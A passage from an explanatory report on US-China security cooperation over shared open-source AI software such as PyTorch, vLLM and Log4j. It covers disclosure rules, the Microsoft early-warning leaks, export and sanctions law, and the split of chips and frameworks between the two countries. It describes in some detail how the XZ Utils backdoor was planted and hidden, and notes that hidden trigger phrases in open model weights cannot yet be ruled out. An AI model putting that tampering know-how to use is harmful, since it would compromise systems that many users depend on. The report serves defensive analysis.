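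The rules had been in force for less than three months when Alibaba Cloud faced this conflict over a flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, hosts the library, and companies in both countries depend on it. If the recorded text contained an instruction to fetch code from another computer, vulnerable versions of Log4j would fetch the code and run it. An attacker could take over a server by typing a line of text into a login form. The flaw, later called Log4Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

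Chen Zhaojun, a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team, reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021, and Apache's volunteers began work on a fix. On 8 December, according to Bloomberg, Chen wrote again that people in China were already discussing the details, and asked Apache to hurry. Exploit code appeared publicly the next day. Apache released a repaired version by 10 December, then further versions because the first fix was incomplete. Companies around the world spent the rest of the month updating their systems.

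China's industry ministry said it learned of the flaw on 9 December from other security organisations. On 22 December the Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on threats and flaws. The ministry's stated reason was that the company had not reported a serious flaw to it in time. Alibaba Cloud responded that its engineer had followed normal industry practice by telling Apache. It admitted that it had not realised how serious the flaw was and had not shared the information promptly, and promised to improve.

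The ministry punished Alibaba Cloud for not reporting the flaw to the government, and did not publicly object to its report to Apache. It is less clear whether the company broke the rules. The duty to report within two days covers a provider's own products, and Apache was Log4j's provider. Officials could argue that the duty applied because Alibaba Cloud's services used Log4j. But the ministry did not need to settle the point, because it suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine.

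The penalty was mild, but large companies probably still understood it as a warning. A Chinese firm that finds a serious flaw upstream now has strong reason to tell the government as well as the maintainers, whether or not the law clearly requires it. Yet Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws upstream. Zhou and Song, of the same company, later reported the `torch.load` flaw to PyTorch. If that flaw affected Alibaba Cloud's own services and the company followed the rules, the ministry would have known about it before the public did.

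The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined Log4Shell in 2022, worried that the two-day rule could give Beijing time to exploit flaws before defenders could patch them. It found no evidence that China had used its early knowledge of Log4Shell. This offers limited reassurance, because the ministry said it had learned of the flaw only when it was about to become public.

### Microsoft's early warnings

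Microsoft faced this conflict as the owner of the software. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has given selected security companies, some of them Chinese, details of flaws before Microsoft publishes the fixes. The companies use these details to prepare their products to detect attacks, so their customers are safer when a fix comes out and attackers start studying it.

At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft planned to publish a fix on 8 July. According to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, members of the programme received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft found that attackers were trying to use the flaws as early as 7 July.

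The fix was incomplete, and within two weeks attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China. China's government denied involvement in hacking. Bloomberg reported in July that Microsoft was investigating whether its early notices had leaked.

In August, Bloomberg reported that the company would respond by no longer giving *proof-of-concept code*, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the public fix.

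Microsoft did not publicly establish that a Chinese member had leaked anything. An attack one day before the fix is suspicious, but the contest had shown in May that the flaw existed, and someone else could have rediscovered it. Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese security company from the programme in 2012 for leaking information, and it reportedly suspected at least two other Chinese members after attacks on its Exchange email software in early 2021. Both episodes came before China's rules took effect, so the rules cannot be the only cause of the distrust.

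Microsoft's new test was based on the law in a member's country, so Chinese companies lost access to the code even if they had kept every secret. The two-day rule may not require a security company to report a flaw in Microsoft's product, since it mainly covers flaws in a provider's own products. Microsoft evidently decided that it could not rely on that reading, or on Chinese companies being free to refuse a request from the state.

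Keeping the code from these companies may delay their customers' protection against new attacks. If attackers exploit a SharePoint flaw on the day Microsoft fixes it, a hospital in Chengdu that relies on a Chinese security product may now go longer without that protection. The fix itself still reaches that hospital and one in Chicago on the same day, and a researcher in China may still report the next flaw to Microsoft.

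## Can code from a rival country be accepted safely and lawfully?

Accepting a contributor's code takes more trust than accepting a report of a flaw, because maintainers can write the repair for a reported flaw themselves, while contributed code goes onto the computers of everybody who installs the next release. If the contributor works in a rival country, the maintainers have to consider whether that country's government was involved in the change. They also have to know whether their own government allows them to accept it.

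Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might work together on AI safety. They judge shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder than drafting common protocols or researching verification mechanisms, which are technical ways of checking claims about AI systems. Partners can write a protocol without touching each other's systems, but shared infrastructure includes software that they all run, and one of them could deliberately put a backdoor into it. Bucknall and colleagues add that this risk is no reason to avoid shared infrastructure altogether.

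They were writing about tools for safety research, but their objection about tampering applies at least as strongly to PyTorch, since far more people run it. Their other worries matter less here. They fear that cooperation could reveal sensitive information, but PyTorch's code is already public. They also fear that it could advance a rival's AI, which is a fair concern for code that makes PyTorch faster on Huawei's chips but hardly applies to fixing `torch.load`. Tampering is the serious problem, and in 2024 it happened to an open-source project that much of the world's Linux software depends on.

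### How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils

Lasse Collin had maintained the XZ Utils compression tool for years, unpaid. On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three popular versions of Linux, the SSH server loaded the tool's library, liblzma, through another component. Administrators use SSH to log in to machines remotely, including the servers that train AI models. Whoever controlled XZ Utils could therefore tamper with remote logins on many computers.

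*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained that control. Tan's first patch, in October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight.

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. An account named Dennis Ens joined in the next month. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Both accounts kept pressing him to hand the project over to someone else. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes.

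The pressure worked, and by the end of December 2022 Tan could add code to the project directly. According to The Intercept (2024), Tan needed nobody's approval to do so. Tan published a first release in March 2023. Two days later, Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source projects, so that its reports about XZ Utils went to Tan.

Tan planted the backdoor in two parts. On 23 February 2024, Tan added most of the hidden code to the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression project needs such files, some of them deliberately damaged, and they cannot be read like source code. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release package included an altered build script, absent from the repository, that extracted the hidden code and put it into the library. On an affected machine, the attacker could send a secret signal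 at the start of an SSH connection and then run any command without logging in.

Tan also asked a Fedora developer to adopt the new version. When Red Hat's testing tools began reporting memory errors in liblzma, Tan published a false explanation and quietly fixed the hidden files in version 5.6.1. An account named Hans Jansen, which had contributed some of the groundwork in 2023, reappeared to urge Debian to upgrade.

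Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian machine were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's own copy of xz, then found that the problem came from upstream (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Because one of the project's maintainers seemed to be the attacker, he warned Debian and a private list of Linux distributors instead of the project. He went public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of xz 5.6.0. Most of the distributions that had adopted the bad versions had put them only in pre-release editions.

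Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Whoever it was spent more than two years building trust, which suggests patience and money. Many people suspected that a state was involved, but The Intercept reported in April 2024 that there was no indication yet either way.

*Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) examines the time zones that Tan's computer recorded with each change. Of 690 entries, 676 showed the time zone of China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the Philippines and part of Siberia. Ten showed a zone three hours ahead of Greenwich and four a zone two hours ahead, which would fit eastern Europe. Anyone can set a computer's clock to any zone, so the 676 could be a false trail and the other 14 mistakes that reveal it. The same entries could equally have come from somebody in Asia who travelled.

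### What review missed

A backdoor got into two releases of XZ Utils even though anyone could read the code, test it and build their own copy. This weakens the argument, made by those who favour accepting code from anywhere, that its origin does not matter because anyone can check open code in these ways.

Reading the repository would not have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor. Collin, who writes as Larhzu (2024), says that the disguised test files were harmless without the code that triggered them, and that this code was never in the repository. Comparing the release package with the repository could have revealed the altered script. But XZ Utils, like many projects, routinely added generated files to its release packages, so an extra file was not unusual. The package's signature was also genuine, because Tan was authorized to make releases.

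Reviewers also missed a change that was in plain view. In February 2024 Tan slipped a typo into a test that checks whether a computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do. The error made the test fail every time, so the program ran without that protection. The project's history lists Collin as the person who entered the change. He may have read it and overlooked the error, though Tan could also have forged his name.

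Building from the repository would have helped more than reading it. A distributor that built its own package from the public source instead of using Tan's would have got the disguised files without the trigger. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, switched to this method on the day Freund raised the alarm. It works even if the builder understands none of the code. It would have failed if Tan had also put the trigger in the repository, but then anyone reading the repository would have had a chance to see it.

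Openness did help once somebody was suspicious. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, could trace the slow logins to particular files in a particular release, and other people extracted the hidden code and confirmed his findings. Debian withdrew the bad version on the day he reported it. The discovery depended a lot on luck, since a better-written backdoor might have added no noticeable delay.

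XZ Utils was also an unusually easy target. It had one tired maintainer, and the second maintainer to join was the attacker. PyTorch has dozens of maintainers, and one of them must approve a routine change. An attacker who copied Tan's approach would have to deceive maintainers from different companies, who would notice a newcomer demanding maintainer rights.

### What it would take to review PyTorch

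The volume of changes makes PyTorch hard to review. When it released version 2.6, which fixed `torch.load`, the project counted 3,892 changes from 520 contributors since version 2.5, about 15 weeks earlier. If checking each change for deliberate tampering took an hour, the work would occupy seven or eight people working 35 hours a week for those 15 weeks.

Reviewing the existing code would take longer. If PyTorch has two million lines and a careful reader manages 200 an hour, reading it once would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Its dependencies would add to that. These are rough assumptions, but even ten times the cost would be small beside what the large AI companies spend on chips. As with any audit of shared code, the difficulty is finding someone to pay for it. AI systems that search code for flaws should make such a review much cheaper.

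Even a full review would miss some flaws. TensorFlow's maintainers accepted the code behind its 433 advisories without noticing the mistakes, and a malicious contributor could introduce the same kind of flaw on purpose. A missing input check looks the same whether the author was careless or working for an intelligence agency, and the maintainers can fix it without deciding which.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and offering large bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. The same approach would suit PyTorch. The bounties would need to cover both the repository and the packages users download, or they would leave open the gap that Tan used.

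The risk also depends on what a contributor sends. A fix for a single known flaw is usually short, and the reviewer knows what it should do. The maintainers can even discard the contributor's code and write their own from the description, which is roughly how TensorFlow's team handled reports from Qihoo 360 and Baidu. Code that supports a new chip is much longer, and often only the chip's maker can test it properly. Huawei keeps most of its Ascend code in a separate package, torch_npu, which an American company with NVIDIA chips has no reason to install.

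### Components that a rival cannot inspect

Chinese developers have a similar worry about American products, and they can do less about it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for China to fit within American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence.

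Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors through which anyone could remotely access or control them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued a few days later that building in such backdoors would be a gift to hackers.

Outsiders could not settle the matter. Engineers in China can read the open kernel modules of Nvidia's driver, but not the chip's design or most of CUDA's source code. They can measure how an H20 behaves, as Freund timed his logins, but only Nvidia could look inside to explain anything odd they found.

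Both sides had other motives, since Nvidia's sales depend on customers believing that its chips are safe, and Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion had some basis. In May 2025 the American senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to include a way of checking their location. A location check does much less than a remote off switch, but a buyer who cannot inspect the chip has to trust the seller that it doesn't contain both.

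Britain tried a compromise with Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's private source code, and from 2014 a board led by British officials supervised the work. The board later reported that it could not confirm that British networks were running the code the centre had inspected. XZ Utils had the same weakness, since its release differed from its public source. The centre also found serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering, not Chinese state interference.

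Anyone can download a model with open weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen, run it on a private network and test it as often as they like. But nobody can yet read its billions of weights and rule out that a particular phrase in the input will make it behave badly.

### What American export rules allow

American companies that sell or send technology abroad must follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department enforces these rules and keeps the *Entity List* of organisations to which exports need a licence. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019 and Cambricon since December 2022. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose FlagGems library belongs to the PyTorch Ecosystem.

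These organisations can still take part in PyTorch because the regulations do not cover published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the US government's online text of the rule, software counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Encryption rarely causes difficulty because, according to the Linux Foundation's *Understanding US Export Controls and Open Source Projects (2021 Update)* (2021), a project has to notify the government by email only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

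Shortly after Huawei's listing, the Linux Foundation (2019) told its members that, in its view, the regulations did not cover working with the company on open code, or its participation in meetings and training, or its membership fees. The Apache Software Foundation read the rule on published code in the same way. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* extends the reasoning to published specifications, hardware designs and ready-to-run programs. It adds that European Union rules treat public software similarly, and that the foundation knew of no discussion about ending the American exemption.

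The foundation has a financial interest in this reading because listed firms pay it membership fees. But the reading closely follows the text of the rule on published code, and a listed company has the same right as anyone else to download PyTorch.

Early warnings about flaws are less clear. Some of the foundation's projects tell known users about a coming security fix before they publish it, typically within two weeks of publication. During that time the fix is not yet public. The foundation relies on a part of the rule that covers material people submit with the intention that it will be published if accepted. The rule names the people who may receive such material:

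- co-authors, editors and reviewers of journals, magazines and newspapers
- researchers doing fundamental research
- organisers of open conferences and similar gatherings.

A Chinese cloud company that gets a warning because it runs the software does not clearly belong to any of these groups. The foundation can argue that the patch is being prepared for publication, which is the purpose of the provision. Still, an embargo that includes a listed company depends on this interpretation, and written confirmation from the Commerce Department would strengthen its legal basis.

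The department has previously allowed some security work with a listed company. When it ended Huawei's temporary general licence in August 2020, it kept a narrow permission to tell Huawei about flaws in its equipment where this was needed to keep existing networks reliable. But an American company would generally need a licence to supply Huawei with unpublished code or private technical help.

### Sanctions and the Linux kernel

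In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the file that lists who maintains each part of the code. He cited only compliance requirements and said the developers could return if they provided enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision and refused to reverse it. Some kernel developers objected to the lack of explanation, and Serge Semin, one of those removed, wrote a long farewell describing himself as a volunteer.

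The Linux Foundation gave a fuller explanation in January 2025 in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source*. *The Linux Foundation on global regulations and sanctions*, an item from the Linux news site LWN.net, presents it as the reasoning behind the removals. The problem was a different body of law, the sanctions that the Treasury Department enforces through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Americans are barred from nearly all dealings with the people and organisations on OFAC's main list, of Specially Designated Nationals. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by listed parties, even if the company itself is not on the list.

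OFAC has no general exemption for published software. Most of its programmes exempt "informational materials", which appear to include source code, but still prohibit services. The table shows how the Linux Foundation interprets the two systems for a company taking part in an open project.

| Activity | Company on the Entity List | Company under full OFAC sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a fix nobody asked for | Allowed | Probably allowed |
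| Discusses and improves the fix with maintainers | Allowed | Probably prohibited |
| Adds support for its own chip | Allowed | Probably prohibited |
| Pays membership fees | Allowed | Prohibited |

We say "probably" because OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open source. Maintainers still have good reason to be cautious, since the sanctions apply whether or not a person knew about them. A volunteer who discusses a bug with a contributor may need to know who employs that person and who owns the employer.

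Full sanctions on Huawei would change PyTorch a great deal. Huawei's work on Ascend closely resembles the foundation's example of a forbidden contribution, a driver that makes a sanctioned company's processor work. PyTorch also requires contributors to sign a licence agreement before it accepts their code, and a sanctioned company cannot make such a contract with Americans.

Security would suffer too. If an engineer at a sanctioned company reported a flaw like the one in `torch.load`, the maintainers could read the report and write a fix. On the foundation's reading, they could not safely ask the engineer which versions the attack works on or whether the fix had stopped it. Such questions matter because a first fix can be incomplete, as Apache's was for Log4Shell. The foundation calls this disappointing and hopes governments will exempt open-source work, but it also warns projects not to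 overreact, because such cases are rare.

### Proposals to track foreign contributors

On 17 December 2025 Cotton (2025), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Cotton warned that state-backed developers had begun to exploit the trust on which open source depends. He asked for the federal government to get better at identifying where open-source code comes from and to track contributions from developers in "adversary nations", but he did not ask for a ban. CyberScoop counted the letter among several warnings from Congress that year about Chinese involvement in open source. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear whether the coming national cyber strategy would address open source.

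Cotton's examples differ in strength. XZ Utils shows how much damage a patient attacker could do, but nobody knows which country Tan worked for, if any. Cotton also cites fast-glob, a small file-finding tool that the Pentagon uses, because its only maintainer lives in Russia. Hunted Labs, the security company that drew attention to the project, did not report any malicious code in it, and the maintainer told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody had ever asked him to tamper with it. Cotton's third example is that Alibaba and Huawei rank among the world's top 20 contributors to open source. The ranking measures how much they contribute, not whether their code is harmful.

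Chinese law can require companies to give the state technical help, so a Huawei engineer who has been honest for ten years could be ordered to help tomorrow. Maintainers who know where contributors work can take this into account. Chinese developers might raise a similar concern about American companies, which also answer to their government and have more influence over PyTorch's releases.

Tracking would not have caught Jia Tan, who gave no real identity. Suppose a project has 1,000 contributors, 200 of whom openly work in China or Russia, and two of the 1,000 are attackers. One is among the 200, and the other claims to live elsewhere. A contributor in the first group is then four times as likely to be an attacker as one of the other 800 (0.5% against 0.125%), which could justify reading that group's code more closely. But if the project excluded all 200, it would lose the fixes of 199 innocent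 contributors and still have the other attacker.

The Pentagon's policy is stricter than Cotton's request. Cotton quotes a memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, says the department will not buy software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence". Read literally, that could rule out much of the software that runs AI models, including PyTorch and vLLM, which contain code by engineers at Chinese companies.

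Screening can also lead contributors to hide where they come from. The Linux Foundation describes a common pattern in which a project turns away a sanctioned company's developer and then receives the same patch, or a very similar one, from another account, sometimes an anonymous one. Maintainers who could have asked a named engineer at a known company about the change then have to judge a patch from a stranger, as Collin did in 2021.

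## Are the two countries moving to separate software?

Each country could protect itself from the other's code by not using it. American export controls have already pushed Chinese companies to build replacements for Nvidia's chips and CUDA, and officials in both countries want their people to rely less on the other country's AI models. But the separation is uneven, and Chinese companies are becoming more involved in PyTorch.

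### Chips and the software that runs them

Huawei's Ascend processors are among the leading Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. They use CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN includes a compiler, a library of basic operations and HCCL, which lets chips exchange results as Nvidia's NCCL does. Programs written for CUDA do not run on CANN. In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had chosen not to support CUDA, although many other chip makers do.

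Leading Chinese models now run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but most of their training still happens on American ones. Within hours of DeepSeek releasing a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said that all its Ascend supernodes, large groups of linked chips, could run the model for users. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training. Huawei also said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, which could mean anything from a short final stage to most of the work. *SLAI T-Rex*, a July 2026 technical report, describes doing the later stages of V4's training on Ascend after DeepSeek had already built the models. This is evidence that such work is possible on Ascend, though adapting a finished model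 takes much less computing than building one.

A harder test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (November 2026) relayed the plan from a Chinese newspaper, which relied on industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, notes that this would extend the two companies' partnership from running models to training them in full. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called training on Chinese chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*.

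DeepSeek is also making it easier for other developers to switch from Nvidia to Ascend. On 30 September 2026 it published two libraries for Ascend, one for calculations and one for communication between chips. Their programming interfaces closely follow those of DeepSeek's Nvidia versions, so developers can keep much of their code. The same release improved Ascend support in TileLang, a language for writing programs that run directly on AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports that TileLang still works with Nvidia's GPUs, so both countries can share a tool that helps Chinese companies leave CUDA.

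Huawei has opened much of CANN as well. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised that Huawei would publish the source code by the end of 2025, except for the compiler and the virtual instruction set, for which it would open only the interfaces. Huawei (2026) later announced that it had "fully open-sourced" CANN, but the components it listed did not include the compiler. Outsiders can probably still read more of CANN than of CUDA.

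American researchers can read CANN's code but have little opportunity to test it, because they may never have an Ascend chip to run it on. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world without a licence could break American export rules.

American and Chinese developers share a shrinking amount of chip-level software, but the change is slow because Chinese companies still train on Nvidia's chips. As these companies move work to Huawei's Ascend chips, their engineers will have less reason to look for flaws in Nvidia's CUDA software, and Americans will lose some of the help they now get from Chinese engineers in finding those flaws.

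### Frameworks

China has its own alternatives to PyTorch. Baidu open-sourced PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei open-sourced MindSpore in 2020. *AcOrch* (2026), a paper about training on Huawei's Ascend chips, cites benchmarks in which the chips ran faster with MindSpore than with PyTorch. A company that already owns Ascend chips therefore has some reason to switch to MindSpore.

Huawei works on PyTorch anyway. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, and few will rewrite them to suit a chip. Chip makers can attach their hardware to PyTorch without changing its main code, through a mechanism called PrivateUse1. On an Ascend chip it works like this:

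1. A model calls a PyTorch operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.
2. PyTorch's *dispatcher*, the part that chooses which code to run, checks what kind of device holds the data.
3. For an Nvidia GPU, it chooses the CUDA version that comes with PyTorch. For an Ascend chip, it looks under PrivateUse1, a label reserved for devices whose code lives outside the project, and finds the function that Huawei's torch_npu package has registered there.
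4. That function passes the work to CANN, which runs it on the chip.

The developer's model code can stay nearly the same. Much of PyTorch also stays the same, including the part that calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, so a repair to this shared code helps users of both kinds of chip.

Developers once had to load the chip maker's package by hand in every program. PyTorch proposed loading it automatically, so that programs written for Nvidia's chips would need fewer changes. This adds a small risk, since a malicious package could register itself as a chip and run whenever a program imports PyTorch. But an attacker who has already gotten a package onto a machine has other ways to start it, as the Agent Framework attack showed.

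Huawei keeps torch_npu, its add-on for Ascend chips, outside PyTorch, so it can release the code whenever it likes, which PyTorch lists as an advantage for chip makers. But each new version of PyTorch can break the add-on, and Huawei then has to repair it. Huawei publishes a separate torch_npu release for each PyTorch version, so Ascend users could not safely move to PyTorch 2.6.0, which fixed a flaw in `torch.load`, until the matching torch_npu was ready.

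Huawei and Cambricon can reduce this work by improving PyTorch itself. One result is OpenReg, a simulated chip in PyTorch's code. According to PyTorch's *OpenReg*, the project uses this simulated chip to test PrivateUse1 automatically, so developers can notice when a change breaks the mechanism even if they have never used a Chinese chip. The notes of the Accelerator Integration Working Group (2025) list three Huawei engineers at a meeting on 20 November 2025 with people from Intel and Amazon's cloud business. One of the engineers, Jiahao Chen, presented the progress on OpenReg.

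Huawei wants PyTorch to develop and publish support for its Ascend chips in the same way as CUDA support. Fred Li, who leads Huawei's open-source work on computing, described the aim in September 2026 as "native development, native release, native distribution". This would put more of Huawei's code through public review, but it would also give PyTorch's maintainers more code to check, some of it for chips they cannot easily get.

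The engines that serve finished models are more divided. On Ascend, vLLM needs the vLLM-Ascend plugin. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes using it on a machine with 16 Ascend chips, first to grade the answers of 20 language models and then to test a model that reads images. The plugin needed 12 repairs before both jobs ran correctly. One error caused a crash only when the first real request arrived, and another silently corrupted the results. Because the chips sometimes failed under load, a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

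Yu deliberately used some of the most demanding features on a single machine, so simpler models would probably cause less trouble. The study did not check whether security fixes arrived late, but Yu found that the plugin replaces substantial parts of vLLM and lags behind it. If vLLM's maintainers repair a flaw in a part that the plugin replaces, Ascend users stay vulnerable until somebody makes the same repair in the plugin. Yu recommends not changing the version of any component once the setup works, which is sensible for reliability but makes old flaws more likely to remain.

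Cambricon stays closer to the original. TrendForce reports that Cambricon had DeepSeek V4 running through vLLM on the day of release and published its code on GitHub. Overall, the shared part of the frameworks is growing, because Chinese chip makers are adding to PyTorch and vLLM instead of abandoning them. The two countries are diverging in the code for each company's chips.

### Model hubs

Hugging Face's website has been unreachable from mainland China without special software since 2023. Chinese developers can instead change one setting to make their tools download from a mirror, or use another hub, ModelScope. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek still publish their models on Hugging Face for users abroad, so the files on the two hubs overlap heavily, even though most American and Chinese users download them from different places.

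As with mirrors of PyPI, this arrangement delays clean-up after Hugging Face removes a malicious model, and ModelScope's staff also have to find and remove any copy on their own site. Users who download from a mirror have to trust its operator. Hugging Face publishes a fingerprint for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Users can check their download against it, but only if they get the fingerprint from somewhere other than the mirror.

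On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the site hosts over three million models and that 18 million developers use it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The newspaper adds that competing chip makers may still be less willing to rely on it. Huawei and Cambricon have the same reason for caution, and Chinese regulators already suspect Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips. But Hugging Face was an American company before the purchase, so the sale does little to change the American government's power over it.

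Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. There is no public sign yet that China is reviewing the deal. Chinese law normally requires approval only when at least two of the companies each have large sales in China, and Hugging Face almost certainly does not. But the regulator can also ask for a review of smaller deals.

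China has used this power against Nvidia before. It approved Nvidia's purchase of the network-equipment maker Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included supplying Chinese customers without discrimination. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated Chinese antitrust law and said the investigation would continue. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China's semiconductor regulations on U.S. may also impact SK hynix* (2025), Nvidia has said that Chinese officials are examining whether obeying American export controls counts as discrimination. A similar condition on Hugging Face could leave Nvidia facing conflicting demands if Washington told the site to remove Chinese models.

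The two countries already share hubs less than they share frameworks. The purchase will probably push them further apart, but Chinese developers who want foreign users will still need a site that foreigners use.

### Government policy

Most of the recent political pressure is on models. MacCarthy describes an investigation of Chinese models by two House committees, and bans by the Defense Department and other agencies on using them in government systems. The State Department has told its embassies to warn other countries about them. MacCarthy expects a wider American ban unless policy changes. He would prefer safety tests for every country's models, with sites such as Hugging Face hosting foreign open models only if they pass. That would keep Chinese models available to Americans but give the sites' operators a lot of checking to do.

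MacCarthy reports that Chinese officials have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor them. He also thinks China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Americans could then no longer test those models on their own machines.

China is also trying to replace foreign software more generally. According to press reports, a 2022 government directive told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other industries to replace foreign software in their office and business systems by 2027. The replacements often contain the same open-source code as the products they replace. Huawei's openEuler, for example, is a Chinese operating system built on the Linux kernel. A state-owned bank that switches to it no longer relies on an American supplier, but it still needs flaws in Linux to be fixed, and Huawei's engineers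 are now responsible for passing on the fixes.

Neither government has told its developers in general to stop using PyTorch. In *Divergence without divorce*, an opinion article in the state-owned *China Daily*, Chen and Chen (2025) warn that Washington could drive developers towards other software by limiting access to PyTorch and TensorFlow. That overstates American restrictions, since the export controls don't cover published code and anybody in China can download both frameworks. Their broader argument, that the two countries are drifting apart unevenly but still need common standards, fits the evidence better.

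Huawei has also kept its ties to the Linux Foundation. The foundation's head, Jim Zemlin, praised Huawei's contributions at the company's September 2026 conference, according to ITPro's *Huawei reiterates its commitment to open source standards at Connect 2026* (2026). Zemlin is not a neutral judge, because Huawei pays the foundation membership fees.

Policy is therefore reducing what the two countries share in models and chips much faster than in open-source tools.

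### How separation affects security

The clearest benefit of separate software is protection from the other country's tampering. If somebody planted a backdoor in PyTorch, as Jia Tan did in XZ Utils, it would not reach a Chinese company that used only MindSpore. The protection is incomplete, because MindSpore needs packages such as NumPy, a Python library for calculations that developers in both countries install. Criminals are also a threat, and a Chinese framework would not have kept out the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through public registries.

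The main drawback of separate software is that fewer people examine each piece. Suppose 100 people look for flaws in one framework, and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 63%. If the two countries use different frameworks and 50 people examine each, the chance falls to about 40%. If each framework started with 100 such flaws, about 60 would remain in each after a year, compared with 37 in a shared framework.

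AI tools that search for flaws could make up part of the difference, but somebody still has to run them and repair what they find. DeepSeek's Ascend libraries already attract much less attention than its Nvidia ones. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* counted 515 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) for the Ascend calculation library and 8,522 for the Nvidia version. The Ascend library was new, so some of that gap will close. Stars are also a better measure of interest than of careful reading.

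A partial split can be more dangerous than a complete one. A *fork* is a copy of a project that other people develop separately, and it usually inherits the original's flaws. When the original project publishes a repair, attackers can study the change to find the flaw, then exploit it in forks that have not yet copied the repair. If attackers need 22 days to write an exploit, the median that Ablon and Bogart found, and a Chinese fork takes 60 days to copy the repair, its users could face attacks for 38 days. Two frameworks written independently would not have this problem, because a repair to one would usually reveal nothing about flaws in the other.

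Separation also weakens each government's selfish reason to get flaws fixed. An American agency could keep a flaw in MindSpore secret at almost no risk to American companies, and a Chinese agency could do the same with software that only Americans used.

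## How could joint hardening be widened, and what would stop it?

American and Chinese engineers already repair the same code when it suits them. To do more of it on purpose, they would need shared money, quicker warnings or promises from their governments, and officials in either capital could object to any of these. Bucknall and colleagues set out four reasons why a government might hesitate to work with a rival on AI safety:

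- The work could make the most advanced AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
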